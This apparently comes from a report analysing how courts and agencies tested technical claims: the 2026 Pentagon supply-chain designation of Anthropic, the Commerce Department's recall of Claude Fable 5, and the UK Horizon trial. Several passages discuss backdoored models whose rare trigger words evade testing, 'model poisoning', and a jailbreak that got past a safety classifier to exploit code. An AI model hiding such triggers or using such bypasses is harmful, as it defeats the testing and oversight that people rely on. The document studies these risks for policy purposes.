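On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor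 could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Similar acts, or "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
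| Result | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25 |

The second law is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, so the dispute led to two separate cases.

### The claims in a four-page memorandum

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the technical case for the section 3252 designation in a memorandum dated March 2, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The table compares his main claims with the evidence before the California judge, Rita Lin.

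| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors" | The Pentagon's record described no technical means by which Anthropic could use a backdoor |
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation | Once the military has deployed a model, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down |
| Claude could drift, or "degrade as new data is introduced" | A deployed model is static and cannot change on its own |
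| A new version could contain vulnerabilities that are hard to detect | The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before the military uses it |
| Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions | Michael later said he meant a proposal that the Pentagon call Anthropic for exceptions to its two limits |

The evidence in the right-hand column came mostly from Anthropic's own staff, and no independent engineer inspected the systems. But the Pentagon was well placed to contradict the company about access, because the military and its contractors run the networks on which Claude Gov operates. The Pentagon offered no evidence that Anthropic could reach a deployed model, so Lin had good reason to treat the point as settled.

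The evidence on drift counters Michael's claim, but it doesn't rule out every kind of drift. Even a static model may make more mistakes if an enemy introduces new vehicles after Anthropic has trained it. Anthropic also can't make small updates to Claude as it could to ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace the old one. The lasting remedy for drift is therefore to accept a new product from Anthropic.

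Testing before each replacement catches ordinary faults better than sabotage. Testers give the model prompts that resemble real military tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. This should reveal a fault that appears often. But suppose a saboteur trained a model to give bad advice only when the prompt contained a code word found in one prompt in a million. Even 100,000 realistic test prompts would have less than a 10% chance of including the word. The Pentagon could have supported its case with an expert on this problem. Lin noted that it offered no evidence that its tests would miss vulnerabilities, and it did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's technology had found any tampering.

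### From live interference to poisoned updates

The government's account of the danger changed during the case. In a declaration dated March 17, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. A week later, his second declaration discussed only the risk from updates. By the time both sides asked for a final ruling, government lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly build harmful behavior into a new version.

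This argument was much harder to disprove because it concerned models that did not exist yet. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers also argued that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. That description is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier's frontier models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining difference between Anthropic and its competitors was that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted Anthropic.

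An agency may drop a mistaken claim in good faith after learning something from the other side's evidence. But interference with a deployed model was the primary risk in Michael's memorandum, and without it Hegseth's decision lost most of its original technical basis. Lin treated the change as one of several signs that the stated reasons were a pretext.

### How new evidence got into the case

Confining the case to the administrative record would have been a problem for Anthropic, because the record was "entirely silent" on the relevant features of its technology and the company did not see the Pentagon's reasons until after it sued. Anthropic therefore submitted a declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, explaining who could access Claude and who tested it.

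Lin admitted the declaration as background to help her evaluate the integrity of the Pentagon's analysis, and said she was not using it to decide whether the designation was wise or correct. The government had weakened its objection by relying on Ramasamy's description of the tests and by adding two declarations that Michael wrote after the decision. When the government argued that Anthropic should have sent the declaration to the Pentagon instead, Lin replied that the company could not have answered reasons it had not been given.

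In a technical case, background evidence is hard to separate from evidence about whether the decision was correct. A judge who learns that nobody outside the military can reach a deployed model also learns that a central claim in the memorandum is wrong. Lin avoided relying on the distinction by saying that she would have reached the same conclusion on the statute without the declaration. She could also consider outside evidence for Anthropic's constitutional claims, where the usual limit to the record did not apply, and under an exception for bad faith. That exception let her admit an email from March 4, the day after the designation, in which Michael told Amodei that they were "very close here" on a contract.

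These routes would not help every challenger. A company that had received the agency's reasons in advance and did not answer them would have a weaker excuse for bringing new evidence to court. But a judge who has to assess a technical claim on a record that contains nothing about the technology will find it hard to do without some outside explanation.

### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. In her reading, Congress was concerned with covert acts such as planting malicious code, not with a company openly insisting on contract terms. She found nothing connecting Anthropic's open refusal to a secret plan to sabotage its models. The earlier *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* notes that the government had never before applied this designation to a domestic company.

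The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth had to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. His letters to Congress said none were available but did not discuss any. An obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, not from the official negotiating the contract.

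The timing made the Pentagon's reasons look worse. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. Before that, the government's records of several years of work with Anthropic documented no supply chain concerns. Citing *State Farm*, the seat-belt case, Lin concluded that the Pentagon's explanation was implausible and ran counter to the evidence.

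Lin also ruled for Anthropic on constitutional grounds. On its free-speech claim, the company had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. It said Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have been enough. But its lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, in which case accepting the term would not have removed the danger. Lin therefore found that the government had not met its burden of proof.

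In the due process ruling, Lin wrote that the Pentagon's assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of how the technology worked, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if officials had shown it their reasons first. That would have taken much less time than the lawsuit. A developer's explanation is not neutral, but an agency's own engineers can check it.

Lin set aside the designation and barred the government from carrying out its wider ban. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order that military contractors end all business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully ending its contracts.

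### Deference during a war

The D.C. Circuit had taken a different approach from the start, declining on April 8 to suspend the second designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the three judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

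The argument is that wrongly keeping Claude in military systems would be the worse mistake, because people might die, whereas wrongly keeping it out for a few months would lose Anthropic money. This is a good reason for caution in a temporary ruling, which does not decide who is right. It is a weaker reason for a permanent exclusion, which may outlast the conflict. The argument also gives little weight to the effect on other companies, which may decide not to object to military uses they consider unsafe. The judges did recognize that delay would hurt Anthropic, and they scheduled a hearing for May 19.

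At that hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said that, leaving aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time", the Pentagon would still worry that "the model is unpredictable", Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Sharon Swingle, representing the government, instead emphasized trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Her argument was easier to defend than one based on unpredictability alone, which would be a reason to exclude every company's models.

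### The majority's answer on updates

In September, Katsas and Rao ruled that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes their reasoning. The law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic shaped Claude with "noble intentions" but held that manipulation does not require a bad motive.

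Anthropic told the court that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch. Without needing to reject this, the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". In other words, the military can't protect itself by keeping one tested version forever, because that version would become obsolete.

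That point is correct, and it shows a limit in the evidence about static models. But the Pentagon can test each replacement and refuse it. The danger the majority described arises only if the tests miss something, or if the military comes to depend on Claude too heavily to refuse the next version. The second possibility is more convincing. A general whose planning system runs on a two-year-old model may accept a replacement with unwelcome restrictions because the alternative is to rebuild the system during a war.

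The majority's reading of "manipulate" also appears to cover ordinary safeguards. Developers train models to refuse some requests, which changes how the product operates and denies the user a function. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Nobody showed that the company had acted maliciously or even carelessly, but its motive would not matter under the majority's definition. The secretary would still have to find a risk to national security, but an agency could then exclude a product because of a safeguard that another regulator requires.

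The majority gave the Pentagon similar latitude in deciding whether to use less intrusive measures. They reasoned that examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty, so Hegseth could choose "a clean break". They also rejected the free-speech claim. Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected, but they found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

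### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She concluded that Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

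Henderson's reading gives a court a more manageable question, because judges are used to deciding whether someone acted deceptively. A contract that openly states its limits is strong evidence against deception. The military can also plan around stated limits or buy another product, which it cannot do with a hidden flaw. This weighs against a reply the majority could make, that a system that fails in battle is just as dangerous if the supplier gave notice of its limits. Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

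### Where the courts disagreed

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Must the conduct be hostile or covert? | Yes | No |
| Can Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once it is deployed | Yes, when it trains a new version |
| Did the Pentagon properly reject milder measures? | No sign that it considered any | It could choose a clean break |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes | No, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond |
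| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The wording of the two laws explains much of the split. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. The courts barely disagreed about how Claude works, and both rulings are consistent with a model that stays fixed until its developer trains a replacement. The courts differed on whether the developer's influence over that replacement is a risk the law covers.

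The difference in wording does not explain the last row. Lin would probably have ruled for Anthropic on free-speech grounds even if she had applied the 2018 law. She had more to review, including the president's and Hegseth's posts, which attacked Anthropic's ideology and imposed bans far beyond military systems. A government-wide ban is stronger evidence of a wish to punish than a decision about the Pentagon's own suppliers.

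Deference to the government explains much of the remaining difference between the two courts. Government lawyers argued in California that predictions about supply chain risk deserved the most deferential review, the standard the Supreme Court had applied to nuclear waste in *Baltimore Gas*. Judge Lin answered that even maximum deference required some articulable reason to suspect sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority treated balancing the risks of a new technology as the secretary's responsibility.

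The two courts also had different records on notice. In the D.C. Circuit case, the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, the company responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. The majority held that Anthropic could no longer show that the lack of earlier notice had harmed it. Lin applied a test that counted uncertainty against the government, and she refused to presume that a chance to respond before the decision would have made no difference. Officials are less likely to change their minds once they have publicly committed to a decision, so a chance to correct a technical mistake is less useful afterward than before.

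### The best case for each ruling

The D.C. Circuit's ruling is strongest as a response to dependence on a single supplier. The military cannot fully inspect a frontier model, and its tests may miss a carefully hidden behavior, so it must rely partly on the developer's good faith. Anthropic had said it would not accept some lawful uses. Congress wrote a broad definition and gave the decision to the secretary. On this view, a judge should not require evidence of planned sabotage before the Pentagon can protect itself.

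Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, defends the ruling by arguing that the Pentagon need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. That is true, but Lin also accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. The dispute was over whether it could also label Anthropic a security risk, with consequences for contractors that use Claude in their military work. Anthropic argues that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

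The best argument for Lin's ruling is that the government's conduct did not match its stated fear. It had cleared Claude for sensitive work, threatened to force Anthropic to supply it, and kept negotiating after calling the company an unacceptable threat. Agencies later discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's new model, in sensitive settings. The government can reasonably need a product it also considers risky, but it gave Lin no evidence to explain how both could be true here. An article in Lawfare supports her view of the statute, describing its key terms as "espionage verbs". It notes that Congress passed the law after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified military networks.

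Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. He has a point about contracts with unclear boundaries. If Claude recommended targets and an officer approved each one within seconds, the two sides might disagree about whether this was autonomous warfare, and a commander would not want to settle the question during a battle. That is a reason to write clearer terms or choose a different supplier, but it does not show that Anthropic would poison its model.

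### Was Claude reliable enough for autonomous weapons?

Neither designation required a court to decide whether the technical conditions for deploying Claude still held. The test under Section 3252 is whether an adversary might subvert a system, and under the 2018 law it is whether someone might manipulate a product. On the majority's reading, Anthropic's reasons for restricting the model did not matter, so it could lose even if it was right that Claude would make lethal mistakes. Lin read the law as not treating an open contractual limit as sabotage, which meant Anthropic could win even if Claude was perfectly reliable.

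Lin recorded Anthropic's belief that autonomous warfare was beyond Claude's present abilities, but she did not test it. A court testing that belief would have needed a defined task, an acceptable rate of wrongful attacks and results from realistic trials. It would also have had to decide whether Anthropic must prove the model unsafe or the Pentagon must prove it safe. Neither side had to supply this evidence in the contract case, although their disagreement over reliability had helped start the dispute.

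The designations also set no condition that could be checked later. Lin described the section 3252 exclusion as permanent. No future test result would automatically have restored Anthropic's eligibility, whereas Massachusetts prosecutors could use their breath tests again by meeting seven conditions.

### Appeals

The government appealed Lin's preliminary order of March 26, which had blocked its actions while the case continued. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After Lin's final decision in August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal again.

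Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive branch. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force unless a court intervenes, so Lin's ruling alone does not return Claude to the Pentagon's supply chain.

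## A frontier model withdrawn and restored without a court

In June 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were still in court, the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw its two newest models because someone had reportedly found a way around a safeguard. Anthropic changed the safeguard, government researchers tested it, and the department lifted its order after 18 days. No judge ruled on whether the safeguard had failed, whether the new one was good enough or whether the order was lawful.

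### From release to recall in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to reach anything dangerous.

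Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations helped Anthropic try to defeat these safeguards for thousands of hours. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower bypasses were probably unavoidable, so a permission that required a safeguard nobody could bypass would have failed from the start.

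Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

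The order did not fit the reported fault very well. A bypass works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, but the department was acting under export law, which is concerned with foreigners' access. Americans could legally have kept using Fable 5 with the safeguard that had supposedly failed. They lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users.

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the change on X.

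### What "over 99%" means

The government had in practice made a working safeguard a condition of release, so Anthropic trained a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in "over 99% of cases", and that any information that still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards, and according to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But their assessment covered both the old and new safeguards, so it does not explain why the government rejected the first set and accepted the second.

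The 99% figure applies to one known technique, not to any invented later. Anthropic's announcement also does not give the number of trials. If one of 200 attempts got through, the measured block rate would be 99.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 97.6%. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300 blocked attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate was above 99%.

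An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it. But Anthropic monitors use of the model and may cut off a persistent attacker before the hundredth attempt.

A classifier can raise its block rate by blocking more of everything, so a regulator that looked only at that rate would not notice an increase in false alarms. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier stops harmless coding requests more often, but its announcement gives no figure for this either. If developers sent 10 million harmless requests a day, an increase of half a percentage point in false alarms would interrupt 50,000 more of them.

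When a classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. A blocked user may therefore get much the same help unless the older model refuses. The test result supports Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor, but also suggests that the new classifier prevented little harm.

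### Had the safeguard failed?

Anthropic gave the exploit task to at least eight other models, including weaker ones of its own and models from OpenAI and the Chinese lab Moonshot. All produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. Press reports summarized by Mayer Brown described a much more serious bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and write working attack code. An independent expert with access to the report could have tested which account was right by trying the technique on Fable 5 and running the same tasks on competing models.

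The result would still have depended on whether officials asked if anyone could get past the safeguard or if doing so gave attackers anything they could not already get elsewhere. The safeguard could be bypassed, but Anthropic's tests suggested that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company objected that recalling models over every narrow bypass would stop all new releases across the industry.

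Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The scale would let officials say in advance what would trigger a recall. But it would need a rule for combining the scores, since a bypass can be very easy to use and still add almost no ability. The companies drafting the scale also have an interest in where the threshold falls.

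### A license requirement in a private letter

Lutnick's order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a license for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that they often precede public restrictions. The department can therefore use them to stop a shipment quickly while officials write a general rule.

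The letter to Anthropic relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing such use, but considers the rest of the legal theory new. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if they did not receive the technology or code. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it lacked that power. The license requirement also applied to every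 foreigner in the world, although the regulation covers particular countries.

### What a court could still review

Ordinarily, a company could have asked a judge to review the department's reasoning under *State Farm*, the seat-belt case, but Congress removed that option for export controls. Under section 4821 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024), functions exercised under the Act "shall not be subject to" most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its sections on judicial review. The two exceptions concern penalties. So even if the Commerce Department had completely misunderstood Amazon's report, a judge could not have set the order aside for that reason alone. In the Pentagon case, by contrast, Judge Lin could compare the government's technical claims with the evidence.

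The exclusion is sensible because an exporter could otherwise ship sensitive equipment while lawyers argued about whether an agency's reasons were adequate. It works less well for a product that hundreds of millions of people already use, because a mistaken order immediately affects all of them.

A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its legal powers, but usually has to show a plain violation of the statute, not just a poor decision. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (D.C. Circuit, 2022), a textile company disputed the forced-labor finding that had put it on an export blacklist. MLex's *US appeals court rejects injunction in Changji Esquel Textile case* (2022) reports that the appeals court refused an injunction and affirmed the lower court's ruling that the company was unlikely to show that the department had exceeded its powers. A challenge to the Anthropic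 letter might have been stronger, because whether remote use counts as an export is a question of law that a judge can answer without second-guessing any technical finding.

Anthropic could also have brought constitutional claims, arguing that the department denied it due process by withholding the evidence, or that the order punished it for publicly criticizing the government. Judge Lin accepted similar arguments in August. A third argument, that a model is a form of speech, is less certain. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections anyway. These claims would not necessarily have required a judge to decide whether the safeguard worked, but evidence that it did could have helped show that the stated reason was a pretext.

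### A lawsuit that ended with the order

Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had used Fable 5 to build its legal software. It filed in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion alleged that the government had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and a law on economic emergencies allow.

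Section 4821 seemed to bar the last claim, but it covers only functions exercised "under" the export law. Legion could have argued that an order outside the law's limits is not such a function. A judge would then have had to decide what counts as an export before deciding whether ordinary review was available.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic's models came back, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. American courts do not normally rule on an order that is no longer in force. They make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and always end too quickly to litigate, but a party still has to pursue the case. The export order lasted only 18 days. Lin's preliminary order in the Pentagon dispute was quick for a federal court, but it still came 23 days after Hegseth signed the designations.

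### Speed, secrecy and the suspicion of targeting

Officials and engineers restored Fable 5 much faster than Massachusetts restored its breath tests, and Buenos Aires had still not agreed on an audit of its cameras. CAISI could test the safeguards directly instead of relying on written descriptions. Some secrecy was reasonable in June because publishing the details of a working bypass would have helped attackers. That reason became weaker once the new classifier was running, and the department could then have explained what level of protection it required without describing the technique.

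Secrecy also made it hard to tell whether the department had treated Anthropic fairly. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the argument that the recall was arbitrary and was really meant to hurt a company the administration was already fighting. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the department left other models with the same ability alone, which supports that argument. But on June 26 OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the government approved a broad release on July 8. This suggests that officials were worried about powerful new models in general, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order. With a published standard, outsiders could have checked whether that difference was justified.

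### A voluntary framework that works like a license

President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models on June 2, ten days before the recall. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the NSA use a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or create rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue just because officials had ignored its terms.

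The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary system has gaps if important developers stay out or if the review is too short to find the risks. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, argues that the system is not really voluntary and calls it "de facto" licensing. He argues this more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, pointing out that OpenAI agreed to its limited release two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review of any such restriction.

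Conner is right about the incentives, because a company can hardly refuse a request from officials who can order a worldwide withdrawal in one letter and are unlikely to face a judge before the dispute is over. In one way the arrangement is worse for developers than ordinary licensing, which normally has published criteria and lets them appeal a refusal. An article in Just Security predicted that the courts would immediately block a permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. But in June the department cited a statute, and the order ended before any court decided whether the statute applied.

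NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes a more favorable view of the executive order, arguing that a government benchmark for dangerous abilities is what a workable mandatory system would need. The benchmark would be a real improvement on June's improvised test if it measures the right abilities, but independent researchers cannot check that while it stays classified.

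The administration finished the framework around August 1 but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 for the framework's text, the identities of its participants and its legal basis. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, citing national security and commercial confidentiality among other grounds. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the government's list of these records includes the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI labs which partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model. The only legal basis the government pointed to was a draft executive order from May.

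The 28 messages are some of the best evidence for Conner's argument because they show officials approving individual customers before a release. A judge in the records case can read the withheld documents in private and order the government to publish them, but would not assess the tests.

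## Tribunals, expert judges and full trials that test technical claims

Courts and tribunals sometimes have to decide cases in which the main dispute is technical. An English court spent 21 hearing days on a single accounting system. Elsewhere, judges can appoint their own experts, and some tribunals include engineers among their judges.

### Was the accounting software robust?

In 2000, the Post Office introduced Horizon, a computer system later run by Fujitsu, in all its branches. Subpostmasters ran the branches under contract. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants argued that software faults had caused the shortfalls.

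In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the judgment from the second of two trials, Fraser (2019) answered 15 questions that the two sides had agreed in advance. One was how far Horizon was "robust" and "extremely unlikely to be the cause of shortfalls", a performance condition that did not specify what error rate would be too high.

Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, worked from the system's overall record down to individual complaints. The Post Office argued that Horizon had handled about 48 billion transactions in 20 years, and that it would have taken some 40,000 significant bugs to explain the £18.7 million in dispute. Jason Coyne, the subpostmasters' expert, started from Fujitsu's own reports of particular faults.

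A weakness of the top-down argument is that Horizon could work correctly at almost every branch and still cause many of the shortfalls. As an invented example, suppose a software fault creates a large shortfall at 10 of 10,000 branches in a year, while theft and mistakes create one at another 20. Horizon would have caused no large shortfall at 99.9% of branches, but it would have caused a third of the large shortfalls. The subpostmasters who sued had come to court because of shortfalls they could not explain, so they were not a random sample of all subpostmasters.

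The judge preferred Coyne's evidence. Even Worden accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts. The Post Office's lawyer had suggested to Coyne that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money to a bug, but the judge rejected this.

### The known-error log

Fujitsu's staff kept a searchable log of known errors and separate records of individual incidents, called PEAKs. The subpostmasters asked for the log by name before they filed their detailed claim. The Post Office's solicitors replied that such documents, "if they exist", were irrelevant. In October 2016 the solicitors accepted that the log existed but said it had nothing to do with the claim. In July 2017 the Post Office said the log was outside its control and dealt with minor problems. At a hearing that October, its barrister called the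 log a "complete red herring" and gave the example of a printer that needed a kick.

The judge let both experts inspect the log, and both found it highly relevant. A manual from 2001 had explained what the log was. The Post Office also had a right to the log under its contract with Fujitsu, but conceded this only after the trial. Fujitsu then found about 5,000 more entries that it had said it no longer had, too late for either expert to use them.

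The records contained remarks that no witness for the Post Office would have volunteered. In 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote of one fault that "this bug has been around for years". In some cases Fujitsu's staff ruled out a mistake by the user but still closed the report with a code for user error. Anyone who used those codes to estimate Horizon's error rate would have underestimated it, so Fraser rejected the Post Office's statistics based on them.

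The judge could not calculate a better figure because nobody had recorded how many of the Post Office's corrections to branch accounts, more than 100,000 in many years, resulted from bugs. He concluded that there had been a "significant and material risk" of false shortfalls, and gave a separate answer for each version of the accounting system.

| Version | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy Horizon | 2000–2010 | Not remotely robust |
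| Horizon Online (HNG-X) | From 2010 | Slightly better, but its robustness was questionable |
| Horizon Online (HNG-A) | From 2017 | Far more robust, with isolated faults |

The judge could reach these findings without an error rate because he compared several kinds of evidence. One subpostmaster, Mr Latif, testified that he had moved £2,000 between two terminals and the money had vanished from the system. The Post Office said this could not happen if he had followed the correct steps. But it had trusted him to train other subpostmasters, and his account closely resembled a bug described in the records. The judge said he would have reached the same conclusions from the expert evidence alone, although he thought it much better to use the witnesses as well.

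### What the trial cost

The main judgment has more than 960 paragraphs, plus a technical appendix. The judge described it as a "historical analysis" and not a ruling on the software in use in December 2019. The version he criticized most had been out of service for nine years by then.

The Law Gazette reported that by the time of a hearing on costs, the two sides' bills for the whole litigation already exceeded £35 million. The claimants' barrister put the claimants' share at £16.8 million, or about £30,000 each. A subpostmaster with a £10,000 shortfall could not sensibly have brought this case alone. The Law Gazette also reported that the parties settled for £57.75 million after more than three years, days before the judge was due to deliver his findings.

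The Post Office asked the judge to step down in the middle of the trial. He refused, but the interruption meant that the experts testified about 11 weeks after most of the other witnesses. The delay was useful because it gave them time to reconsider their opinions in light of what Fujitsu's staff had admitted under questioning. Most trial timetables give experts a few days at most to do this.

### A presumption that computers work

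Prosecutors had already used Horizon's figures against many subpostmasters in the criminal courts. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, which was a burden in the many cases where nobody doubted the computer. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

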